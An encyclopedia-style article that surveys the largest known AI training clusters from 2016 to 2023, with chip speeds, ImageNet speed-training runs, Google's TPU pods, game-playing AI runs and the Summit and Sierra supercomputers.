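# The largest known AI training clusters, 2016 to 2023

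## What a training cluster is and how its size is measured

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips at a single site, connected by a fast network so that they can train one model together. The chips, also called accelerators, are designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all the work in a neural network. Most of the chips covered here are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for its own data centers. Between 2016 and 2023, AI companies' training clusters grew from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands, and companies used the later ones to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama.

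The size of a cluster limits how large a training run its owner can finish in a reasonable time, so researchers who study AI progress try to track it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the fullest public study of these clusters, found that the speed of the leading ones doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the computing capacity of the record site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest sites now need hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts of power. Clusters are hard to compare because owners disclose little and describe size in different units, giving a number of chips, a speed or a supply of electricity.

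### Why one model needs thousands of chips

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and the unit of speed is the FLOP/s, one such operation per second. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, can do at most 989 trillion FLOP/s, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the 40% rate, a single H100 would need about 800 years to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, which was large by the standards of 2023. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in 29 days if each kept up the same rate.

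Memory is the other obstacle to training a large model on one chip. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, and training needs much more memory than that because it must also store intermediate results.

So developers split the training data among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a copy is too big for one chip, they also split the model across several chips. At each step, every group computes its own corrections to the parameters. The chips then add up the corrections from all the groups, send the total back to every group, and apply it, so that the copies stay identical. The next step begins only after this is done, and a run takes many thousands of steps.

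A slow network leaves chips idle. If the arithmetic of one step takes a second and exchanging corrections takes another half second that cannot overlap with it, every chip in the cluster is idle a third of the time. Spreading the same step over more chips increases the idle share, because each chip has less arithmetic to do while the volume of corrections stays the same. Chip makers therefore put a lot of effort into the interconnect, the network that carries data between accelerators. Nvidia's NVLink connections move 900 gigabytes a second to and from each H100, seven times as much as a standard PCIe slot. Google sells time on pods, which are fixed groups of TPUs with their own dedicated links.

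Published speeds don't account for the network. Pilz and colleagues warn that some machines with high published speeds may have networks too weak for efficient training, but say an owner can usually replace the network for 10 to 20% of the cost of the whole system.

### Chips, speed and megawatts

The number of chips is the easiest figure to disclose and the least informative, since one H100 has the peak speed of almost fifty P100s, Nvidia's data center chip of 2016. Peak performance accounts for this difference by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum speed the manufacturer advertises for each. No real program reaches that speed, and the figure depends on the precision of the arithmetic.

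Precision is the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, and a 16-bit number carries between two and four. Physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small errors pile up, but neural networks work well with less precise ones. Shorter numbers take less memory and let the chip do more multiplications per second. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's reference notes give the H100's matrix units a peak of 67 trillion operations a second in 64-bit, 989 trillion in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. AI developers mostly trained in 32-bit formats until the late 2010s, then moved to 16-bit, and more recently have begun moving to 8-bit.

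Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit, twice Lockwood's figure, with an asterisk to show that the number assumes sparsity. Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip zeros when they fall in a particular pattern, and it doubles the standard rate, according to the white paper issued with the chip (NVIDIA, 2022). Tübingen ML Cloud's user guide, *H100*, also states that the values without sparsity are half those listed. Large training runs seldom have such zeros to skip, so 989 trillion FLOP/s is the number to use.

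The table below gives 16-bit peaks in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP/s) for the main chips of 2016 to 2023. The TPU v4 figure is the best supported, because Google Cloud's *TPU v4* page and Jouppi and Swing (2023), two Google engineers, agree on it. The TPU v3 figure comes from The Next Platform, a trade publication, and the TPU v2 figure from the encyclopedia entry *Tensor Processing Unit*. The V100 and A100 figures are Nvidia's usual ratings, and a rough check supports both. Pilz and colleagues list how many chips of each type their dataset contains and what share of its total 16-bit speed each type contributes. If an H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s, those shares imply about 127 for a V100 and 310 for an A100. The P100 figure is also the usual rating, but it has not been checked this way.

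| Accelerator | Maker | 16-bit peak without sparsity (TFLOP/s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | Nvidia | about 21 | usual rating |
| V100 | Nvidia | 125 | usual rating; shares in Pilz and colleagues imply 127 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 312 | usual rating; shares in Pilz and colleagues imply 310 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 989 | Lockwood; half of NVIDIA's figure with sparsity |
| TPU v2 | Google | 45 | *Tensor Processing Unit* |
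| TPU v3 | Google | 123 | The Next Platform |
| TPU v4 | Google | 275 | Google Cloud; Jouppi and Swing |

The sixfold increase from the P100 to the V100 came mainly from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. They greatly speed up AI work but have little effect on most other software.

The remaining measure, megawatts, is useful because a site's power supply is hard to hide and physically limits what the site can hold. But a megawatt figure may refer to the chips, the computers that contain them, or the whole building with its cooling. Pilz and colleagues estimate the building's power by multiplying the maximum power of the chips by 2.03, to include the other computing equipment, and then by the PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of a data center's total power to the power that reaches its computers. For 10,000 H100s at 700 watts each, this gives 7 MW for the chips,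 about 14 MW for the computers and, at their PUE of 1.14 for 2023, about 16 MW for the site. These are all maximums, and average consumption is lower. Even a single chip can have two plausible figures. The Next Platform puts the TPU v3 at 450 watts, while the efficiency listed in *Tensor Processing Unit* implies about 220. One is probably a design maximum and the other an average.

### Tianhe-2, large by two measures out of three

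The measures can rank the same machine very differently. The clearest example is Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that the National University of Defense Technology developed for scientific and government work. In June 2013 it took first place in TOP500 (2013), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It had 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, three in each of its 16,000 nodes, and needed 24 MW of power. Among the ten leading AI machines of January 2019, the one with the most chips was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 MW. Yet Pilz and colleagues found that Tianhe-2 was not among the top ten by AI performance.

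The explanation lies in the chips. Each Xeon Phi delivered about 1 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, as TOP500's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* notes, and had no special circuits for 16-bit matrices. With its ordinary processors included, the whole machine had a 64-bit peak of 54,900 TFLOP/s in the table of TOP500 (2013). About 440 V100s reach the same number on paper in 16-bit, and Summit had more than sixty times as many as that. (A footnote in Pilz and colleagues gives Summit ten times the speed that its chips allow. This must be a slip, because the same paper has the leading machine of 2025 at just over fifty times Summit.)

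The comparison is slightly artificial because the 48,000 Xeon Phis were no longer there in January 2019; the university had replaced them during 2018 with Matrix-2000 chips of its own design. The upgraded machine still ranked fourth in the world in TOP500's *November 2018* (2018) list, but that ranking is a limited guide to AI performance. TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a benchmark that solves linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and owners enter only if they wish to. Pilz and colleagues give a later example. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Linpack scores, 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Eagle's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is almost seven times higher because Eagle has GPUs and Fugaku has none.

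### From the machine to the training run

A cluster's peak gives the most it could do in a second. To estimate how much computing went into a model, one also needs to know how long the run lasted and how much of the peak it achieved:

training compute = chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for the network, for their own memory, or for someone to repair a fault and restart the job. Ten thousand A100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would do 10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 10^25 FLOP.

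Developers often publish the number of chips and sometimes the duration, but utilisation is usually a guess. Pilz and colleagues assume an average of 40%. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large language model ran at about 60% of peak on Google's machines. Assuming 40% for a run that achieved 60% would underestimate its compute by a third, which is tolerable. Mistakes over precision are worse. The H100's headline 8-bit speed with sparsity is four times its 16-bit speed without sparsity, so using it in the formula for a 16-bit run gives an answer four times too high.

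The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the number of chips from the length of the run and an estimate of its total compute. Outsiders use this method to estimate the size of clusters that nobody has described. The result includes only the chips the run needed, and the whole machine may be much larger. Pilz and colleagues did this calculation for the largest known runs since 2019 and found that the biggest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance required.

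### Where a cluster ends

Each of these sums requires deciding which chips belong to the same cluster. If a company owns 50,000 accelerators spread across five states, they could count as one cluster or five, depending on the definition. Pilz and colleagues considered limiting a cluster to chips in a single building, on one data center campus, or within a fixed distance such as two or five miles. They also considered setting no distance limit and counting any system able to train a large model.

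They limited a cluster to one campus, and "single site" here likewise means one contiguous data center campus, which may hold several buildings. They rejected the single building as the limit because a fast network can join several halls on the same grounds. A fixed distance would have required exact locations, which they lacked for most of the machines. Having no limit would in some ways match actual practice best, since both Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at more than one campus. But it would require knowing how the sites connect to one another, which public reports almost never include.

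The choice is practical, but it has drawbacks. The dataset doesn't count several campuses as one machine, even when a single training run spans them. It can also include a campus whose chips lack an adequate network, because Pilz and colleagues reason that the owner could easily install one. Outsiders often can't tell where a company's chips are. Amazon's cloud division announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 without saying whether each was on one campus, so Pilz and colleagues left them out.

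### Announced, operational, confirmed

A press release about a cluster may describe a plan, a machine already running, or the machine that trained a particular model, and later accounts often confuse the three. An announced cluster is one that its owner has said it will build. Pilz and colleagues left 113 of the 825 entries in their data out of the analysis because those machines were still only planned.

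Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the public database that continues the work of Pilz and colleagues, lists a cluster as operational once more than 80% of its GPUs are available for training. A separate rating covers how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described. The operational date is usually approximate. By default, Epoch AI uses the first day on which it has confirmation that the cluster is running, often a few months after it actually started. Owners may instead present a system before it is ready. Tianhe-2 had already run its benchmark and topped the world ranking in June 2013, months before its installation at the supercomputer center in Guangzhou.

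Confirmed use requires a statement by the model's developer or the cluster's owner that the cluster trained that model. A company's possession of a suitable cluster at the right time is good circumstantial evidence, but large companies have many clusters and also use them to run finished models for customers. Pilz and colleagues looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They found a plausible cluster for about half of the models and official confirmation for only a third. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is among the unconfirmed cases. Eos-DFW, a cluster Nvidia ran with the cloud company CoreWeave, appears to fit the published description of the training, but Pilz and colleagues found no public report linking it to the model.

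## 2016 to 2018: GPU clusters in the hundreds and the first TPU pods

One of the largest AI experiments published in 2016 used 800 GPUs, but each GPU trained a different model. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described a Google system that designs neural networks automatically. A small network called the controller proposes a design, a GPU trains a network with that design, and the system adjusts the controller based on the trained network's accuracy. A hundred copies of the controller each had eight designs training at a time, one per GPU. The system tried 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and the best was about as accurate as the best hand-designed network.

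Accounts differ on how long the search took. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. Another survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days and identifies the GPUs as K40s, an Nvidia chip older than the P100. Each GPU trained 16 designs one after another, so each design averaged 21 hours if the search took two weeks, or 42 hours if it took 28 days. Zoph and Le wrote only that training one network "can take hours".

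Each of the 800 GPUs trained a network on its own and then reported only the network's accuracy, so the GPUs could have been in different buildings without slowing the search much. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a follow-up from Google, used 450 GPUs in a similar way. Each GPU took the next design from a queue whenever it became free, until the search had tried 20,000 designs. Jobs like these show how many chips a company could devote to one project, but not that it had a training cluster of that size.

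### Nvidia's DGX SaturnV

Nvidia did have one. In November 2016 the company entered its in-house machine, DGX SaturnV, in the Top500. It consisted of 124 DGX-1 servers with eight P100s each, or 992 GPUs, and ranked 28th in the world with a Linpack speed of 3.3 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s), as Feldman (2016) reported in *NVIDIA Keeps AI Front and Center at SC16*. In 16-bit arithmetic its peak was about 21 PFLOP/s. (An infographic from NVIDIA (2016) counts 125 servers, a difference of less than 1%.)

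The Next Platform put the power of the whole system at 350 kW, a little less than the 124 servers could use at their maximum of 3.2 kW each. At that power, according to Feldman, SaturnV was the most energy-efficient supercomputer on that month's Green500, the efficiency ranking that accompanies the Top500. Nvidia used the machine for its own work. In a company text reprinted in Guru3D's *NVIDIA Announces Volta Powered SaturnV AI Supercomputer*, Nvidia wrote that SaturnV was helping it build software for self-driving cars. It is unknown whether a single model ever used all 992 GPUs.

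A year later Nvidia announced a much larger version, with 660 servers and 5,280 V100s. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Announces SaturnV AI Supercomputer Powered by "Volta"* (2017) put its 16-bit speed close to 1,000 PFLOP/s. That looks too high, since 5,280 V100s at 125 TFLOP/s each total 660 PFLOP/s.

It is also unclear how much of this machine existed at the time. TechPowerUp described it as it would be "when complete", and Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's upgraded SaturnV with Volta DGX-1 GPUs* reported that Nvidia was still installing the new servers. But an infographic that NVIDIA (2017) had prepared in October already described the 660 servers in the present tense.

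### The race to train ImageNet quickly

The best evidence that whole clusters could train a single model comes from a race, begun in 2017, to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is an image classifier with 25 million parameters, and ImageNet is a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training usually goes through all the photographs 90 times, which took a server with eight P100 GPUs 29 hours.

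*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) describes how Facebook cut this to an hour with 256 P100s. Five months later, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda, 2017) reported 15 minutes at the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, using all 1,024 P100s in its MN-1 cluster. In July 2018, a team mostly from the Chinese internet company Tencent reached 6.6 minutes with 2,048 Nvidia P40s (Jia, Song and colleagues, *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision*, 2018). Accuracy in the table is the share of test photographs for which the network's first guess is right.

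| Date | Owner | GPUs | Images per step | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 8 P100s | 256 | 29 hours | 75.3% |
| June 2017 | Facebook | 256 P100s | 8,192 | 1 hour | 76.3% |
| November 2017 | Preferred Networks | 1,024 P100s | 32,768 | 15 minutes | 74.9% |
| July 2018 | Tencent | 1,024 P40s | 65,536 | 8.7 minutes | 76.2% |
| July 2018 | Tencent | 2,048 P40s | 65,536 | 6.6 minutes | 75.8% |

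*Scale out for large minibatch SGD* (2017) reports a 28-minute run with an accuracy of 74.6% on the Stampede2 supercomputer, using Intel processors rather than GPUs. The method worked on up to 1,536 nodes.

These runs were races to finish a small job quickly, and the difficulty was dividing so little work among so many chips. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion operations to classify a photograph and roughly three times as many to train on one. The whole run therefore takes between 1 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP, depending on whether a multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as one operation or two. A run of 10^25 FLOP is millions of times larger.

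### Why large batches harmed accuracy

Going from 8 GPUs to 256 would ideally make training 32 times faster, and Facebook came close to that. Maintaining accuracy was harder. In each step, the GPUs together process one batch of images, and the cluster updates the parameters once, using the average correction across the batch. Goyal and colleagues gave each GPU 32 images per step, enough to limit its idle time, so the batch grew from 256 images on 8 GPUs to 8,192 on 256 GPUs.

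Larger batches mean fewer parameter updates. With 256 images per step, one pass through ImageNet takes 5,000 steps, and the full 90 passes take 450,000. With 8,192 images per step, one pass takes 156 steps, and all 90 take about 14,000. The average correction from 8,192 images is less noisy than one from 256, but no larger. So if the step size isn't increased, the network ends up much too close to its random starting point. When Goyal and colleagues tried this, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 41.7%.

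The length of a step depends on the learning rate, a number by which the software multiplies the average correction before applying it. The solution was to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch, which Goyal and colleagues call the linear scaling rule. If the batch grows by a factor of k, so does the learning rate. The argument for it compares k ordinary steps with one large step that uses the same images:

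k small steps: w(t+k) = w(t) − (η/n) × the sum, over j from 0 to k−1, of the corrections from batch j computed at w(t+j)

one large step: w′ = w(t) − (η′/kn) × the sum, over the same batches, of the corrections computed at w(t)

Here w is the parameters, η and η′ are the learning rates for the small steps and the large step, and n is the number of images in a small batch. The sums differ only in where the corrections are computed. Each of the k small steps moves the parameters a little, so the corrections for each later batch are computed from a new position. In the large step, the cluster computes the corrections for all the images from the starting point. If the corrections hardly change over such a short distance, the two sums are nearly equal, and setting η′ to kη makes the results nearly equal too. Facebook used a k of 32 and raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2.

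The assumption fails at the beginning of training, when the network is changing fast and a correction computed at one point is soon out of date. Goyal and colleagues therefore added a warm-up. They started at 0.1 and raised the learning rate slightly at every step until it reached 3.2 after five passes through the data. They also tested the alternatives:

| GPUs | Images per step | Learning rate | Error |
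|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 256 | 8,192 | 0.1, unchanged | 41.67% |
| 256 | 8,192 | 0.57 (multiplied by the square root of 32), with gradual warm-up | 26.22% |
| 256 | 8,192 | 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
| 256 | 8,192 | 0.1 for five passes, then 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 256 | 8,192 | gradual rise from 0.1 to 3.2 | 23.74% |

The remaining difference of 0.14 points between the last row and the eight-GPU result is about as large as the random variation between runs. A sudden jump in the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2 was worse than no warm-up, because the error shot up at the jump and training never fully recovered. The square-root rule's poor result was a useful finding because the rule had a theoretical justification.

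Facebook was almost at the largest batch its method could handle without losing accuracy. With 16,384 images per step, the error rose to 24.79%, and above 65,536 training broke down. Goyal and colleagues also tried a version of ImageNet with about five times as many images to see whether more data would allow larger batches, but the limit stayed roughly the same. A company with 512 GPUs therefore could not use Facebook's method on all of them at 32 images each without losing accuracy.

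Later teams raised the limit with further changes to the training method. Akiba and colleagues started with RMSprop, an algorithm that sets the step size separately for each parameter, and gradually switched to the ordinary method. They also started with a lower learning rate than the scaling rule gives. These changes made a batch of 32,768 workable, but the trained model was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than Facebook's.

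Tencent's batch was twice as large again, and ResNet-50 reached only 60.6% accuracy with the team's basic setup. Jia and colleagues raised this to 71.9% with LARS, a published technique that sets each layer's learning rate in proportion to the size of the layer's parameters relative to their corrections. They reached 76.2% by also exempting some parameters from weight decay, a routine penalty that keeps parameters small. These methods did not automatically work for other networks. *Training EfficientNets at Supercomputer Scale* (2020) still lists the loss of accuracy at batches of 16,384 or more among the main challenges of training a newer family of image classifiers on a large machine.

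### The network as the other limit

Facebook's run needed much less bandwidth than its network provided. The corrections to ResNet-50's weights take up 100 megabytes, and adding them up across the cluster means moving about twice that amount at each step. Each GPU took 120 milliseconds to compute its corrections, and the software sent those for each layer while the GPU was working on the next. Goyal and colleagues calculated that this needed about 15 gigabits per second, including overheads, and each server had a 50-gigabit-per-second connection. The 256 GPUs ran at about 90% of the ideal speed.

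MN-1, with four times as many GPUs, lost more efficiency. It had a faster type of network, InfiniBand, but Akiba and colleagues measured an efficiency of 80% compared with a single eight-GPU server and 70% compared with one GPU, which means its 1,024 P100s did the work of about 720.

Jia and colleagues at Tencent at first got only 9% of the ideal speed from a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The standard way to add up corrections cuts the data into as many pieces as there are GPUs, then passes partial sums around a ring. With 1,024 GPUs, the pieces were too small for the network to carry efficiently. The team bundled small pieces together and, for some layers, had the GPUs add up their corrections in groups of 16 before the groups exchanged totals. They also sent the numbers in 16-bit form, which halved the amount of data. With these changes, the cluster reached 99% of its ideal speed when each GPU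 processed 64 images per step.

The team doubled the cluster to 2,048 GPUs but kept the batch at 65,536 images, so each GPU processed only 32 images per step and spent more of its time on communication. Training became 1.3 times faster instead of twice as fast, and the job used about 50% more GPU time. Keeping 64 images per GPU would have required a batch of 131,072, twice the largest at which the team had reported good accuracy, and too large a batch harms the model.

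Teams kept competing to shorten training times until further cuts mattered little, and larger clusters then needed larger models to keep them busy. In November 2018, *Massively Distributed SGD* used ABCI, a Japanese public supercomputer for AI. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019) reports a training time of 74.7 seconds, and *Training EfficientNets at Supercomputer Scale* mentions a run of 67 seconds on Google's TPUs.

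### Google's TPU v2 and v3 pods

The GPU teams built their clusters from servers and network cards that anyone could buy, while Google designed its chip and network together. Google's first TPU, from 2015, could only run trained models, but the second, TPU v2, could also train them. *Google Reveals Major Upgrade and Expanded Role for TPU* (Feldman, 2017) reported that TPU v2 was already in use when Google announced it in May 2017.

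Google announced that each TPU device ran at 180 TFLOP/s and that a pod of 64 devices provided 11.5 PFLOP/s for training one large model. Each device was a board with four chips, so a pod had 256 chips at 45 TFLOP/s each.

The chips in a pod form a two-dimensional torus, a square grid in which each chip links directly to its four neighbors and the chips on one edge link to those on the opposite edge, so that every row and column is a closed ring. The chips can add up corrections by passing partial sums around the rows and then around the columns. Each chip sends data directly only to its neighbors, so the pod needs no separate switches, but a message between distant chips has to pass through many others.

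*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists a speed of 62 gigabytes a second in each direction for one link. It lists the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the pod can send data to the other, as 1,984 gigabytes a second. This equals the combined speed of 32 links. Dividing a 16-by-16 torus down the middle cuts 32 links because each of the 16 rows is a ring and has to be cut twice.

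The TPU v3 pod of 2018 had 1,024 chips at 123 TFLOP/s each, for a total of 126 PFLOP/s. The same calculation for a 32-by-32 torus with slightly faster links gives a bisection bandwidth of 4,480 gigabytes a second. Computing speed was therefore 11 times that of the v2 pod, but bisection bandwidth was only 2.3 times as high. This gap matters less for summing gradients, because that traffic runs between neighboring chips. Google also switched from air to liquid cooling, and the maximum power of a pod's chips rose by a factor of 5.6.

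Because the chips in a TPU v3 pod were wired in a fixed grid, Google couldn't use the pod until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. A job that needed 128 chips also had to wait for 128 adjacent chips to be free. Google removed both restrictions with the optical switches in TPU v4.

Google released details of its second-generation TPU and pods slowly. In May 2017, Clarke could not tell in *Google's second TPU processor comes out* whether "a TPU" was one chip or four. The Next Platform had no explanation of the pod's network in *First In-Depth Look at Google's New Second-Generation TPU* and planned to ask for one. Google clarified the chip count that August at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017*, it did not give the power consumption or the number of pods in use.

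*Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) gave a full account of both chips three years later. During the talk, Cutress (2020) remarked in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* that Google often discusses its chips well after deploying them.

In 2018 Google's cloud customers could rent only one four-chip board at a time, according to TOP500's *Google Offers Glimpse of Third Generation TPU Processor*, so outsiders could not test a pod. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) provides evidence that a full TPU v3 pod could train one model. It describes a ResNet-50 run on all 2,048 cores, two on each of the pod's 1,024 chips.

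### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

The training runs that used the most chips in these years were for game-playing programs. AlphaZero, from Google's sister company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on them (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

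Together, these would be five times the number of chips in MN-1, but the 5,000 first-generation TPUs were not used for training. They were built to run finished networks. Training needs a wider range of numbers than their 8-bit integers offer, as Norrie and colleagues explain. The chips also needed to exchange little data with one another, because each game is separate. A chip playing chess has to receive the latest version of the network from time to time and send back its games, which an ordinary data center network can handle.

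The count of 5,000 first-generation TPUs also cannot be usefully converted into FLOP/s. DeepMind (2018) wrote that a first-generation TPU ran networks about as fast as Nvidia's Titan V, but that the two designs were not directly comparable.

Even the number 64 is uncertain. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published in *Science* a year later, gives 16 second-generation TPUs. The later paper was probably counting boards rather than chips, the ambiguity that had puzzled Clarke, since 16 boards hold 64 chips. Both papers report 300,000 steps of chess training in four hours, which supports this, although Go training was much slower in the later paper, so the runs were not identical. If the 64 were chips, AlphaZero's networks were trained on a quarter of a TPU v2 pod, with a peak of about 2.9 PFLOP/s. Training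 took nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go.

OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, had a similar division of labor. In June 2018 OpenAI was training it with 256 P100s and 128,000 processor cores rented from Google's cloud. The cores ran the game, which is ordinary software and doesn't need a GPU. They were "preemptible", meaning that Google charged less for them but could take them back at any moment. If Google took back a machine that was running a game, the project lost only part of that game. A training cluster could not run on preemptible machines, because when one chip drops out of a synchronized step, all the others have to wait.

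The machines also differed in how often they communicated. The 256 GPUs averaged their corrections about once a second. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version in which a game machine sent in its results about once a minute. Only the GPUs that exchange corrections resemble a training cluster, and their number changed. In a new run that began at the end of June 2018, OpenAI used up to 1,536 GPUs for training and a separate pool of GPUs to choose the moves. It was still renting them, so 1,536 was one tenant's share of a cloud rather than the size of a fixed machine.

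The run lasted 180 days over ten months and ended shortly after OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner and colleagues put its compute at 770 PFLOP/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is more than 20,000 times the compute of an ImageNet run, on a pool of GPUs at most one and a half times the size of MN-1. Nearly all of the difference comes from the length of the run, so totals like this one, which OpenAI tracked in its 2018 estimate of compute growth, are a poor measure of the size of the largest cluster.

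### The largest system in each year

The candidates are the machines whose owners disclosed both the type and the number of chips:

| System | Date | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaturnV | November 2016 | 992 P100s | 21 | running |
| TPU v2 pod | May 2017 | 256 TPU v2s | 11.5 | running |
| MN-1 | November 2017 | 1,024 P100s | 22 | trained one model on all its GPUs |
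| SaturnV, upgraded | November 2017 | 5,280 V100s | 660 | announced, partly installed at most |
| TPU v3 pod | 2018 | 1,024 TPU v3s | 126 | running; a 2019 paper reports training on a full pod |

SaturnV is the best candidate for the largest cluster built for AI in 2016. Zoph and Le used almost as many GPUs, but there is no sign that these formed a single machine, and if they were K40s, they were much slower than SaturnV's P100s. Confidence in this answer should be moderate at best, since Google, Facebook and others had GPUs that they never described. The comparison also excludes scientific supercomputers. Tianhe-2 had 48,000 accelerators, but they were poorly suited to AI. Switzerland's Piz Daint also used P100s and may have had more of them than SaturnV.

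MN-1 is the largest 2017 cluster known to have trained one model on all its chips, though it had only 32 more GPUs than the original SaturnV. But the upgraded SaturnV was probably larger by the end of the year. A V100 has six times the peak speed of a P100, so 22 of the 660 new servers were enough to overtake MN-1, and Nvidia was already installing the new servers in November. A single TPU v2 pod was only about half as fast as MN-1 or the original SaturnV, but Google could have had dozens of pods.

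The largest cluster of 2018 is much clearer than that of earlier years: it was Summit, which had 27,648 V100s. Its peak speed was about 27 times that of a TPU v3 pod and five times that planned for Nvidia's upgraded SaturnV. Among company machines, SaturnV was the largest if Nvidia finished the upgrade that year. If it didn't, the TPU v3 pod was arguably the largest, although Tencent trained a single model on more chips (2,048 P40s).

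## 2018 to 2020: V100 supercomputers from Summit to the GPT-3 cluster

For two years after Summit opened in June 2018, the US Department of Energy owned the two largest disclosed clusters of AI chips in the world. It bought Summit for open scientific research and a sister machine, Sierra, for work on nuclear weapons. The largest cluster that any company disclosed in those years was the one Microsoft built for OpenAI, which had 10,000 GPUs to Summit's 27,648. All three machines used Nvidia's V100, so their GPU counts can be compared directly.

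### Summit and Sierra

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 4,608 computers, called nodes, each with six V100s and two IBM processors. NVIDIA's *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Supercomputer* gives its power consumption as 13 MW. *Summit System Overview* (Papatheodore, 2018) gives a maximum of 55 kW per rack, which is consistent with that figure because Summit's 256 racks would have needed 14 MW if all had reached the maximum at once. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) notes that the building could supply 20 MW.

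The 16-bit peak follows from the number of chips:

27,648 × 125 TFLOP/s = 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 3,460 PFLOP/s

The V100's 125 trillion operations per second come from its 640 tensor cores. Each core can do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, according to *Highly-scalable, physics-informed GANs for learning solutions of stochastic PDEs* (2019). The whole chip can therefore do 81,920 operations per cycle, or 125 trillion per second at about 1.53 billion cycles per second.

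Oak Ridge's own figure was slightly lower, at a peak of 3.3 "exaops", or 3.3 × 10^18 operations per second, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *ORNL Launches Summit Supercomputer* (2018). The laboratory probably used a more cautious rating for the chip, since *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy* (2020) lists Summit's V100s at 120 TFLOP/s, and 27,648 of them total 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By either figure, the footnote in Pilz and colleagues that gives 3.5 × 10^19 is too high by a factor of ten.

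Sierra had 17,280 V100s in 4,320 nodes and needed up to about 11 MW, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sierra* page. Its 16-bit peak was therefore about 2,160 PFLOP/s. The laboratory designed and used it to assess nuclear weapons by simulation instead of underground tests. Sierra had four GPUs per node, while Summit had six. Bronis de Supinski, the head of technology at the laboratory's computing center, said in Newswise's *TOP500 Revealed* that having fewer GPUs per node let each one exchange data faster with the CPUs, which mattered a great deal for the laboratory's programs.

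Neither machine was easy to get for a long training run. Scientists had to submit proposals for peer review to get time on Summit. On Sierra, where the work was classified, a job in the main queue could use at most 2,048 nodes (8,192 GPUs) for at most 24 hours.

### A climate network on 27,360 GPUs

In 2018 researchers used 99% of Summit's GPUs to train a single neural network to find extreme weather in the output of climate simulations. The network, described in *Exascale deep learning for climate analytics* (Kurth, Treichler and colleagues, 2018), labels each pixel of a simulated weather map as part of a tropical cyclone, part of an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) or neither. According to *MLPerf HPC* (2021), this was the first deep-learning application to run at the full scale of Summit, and it won the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

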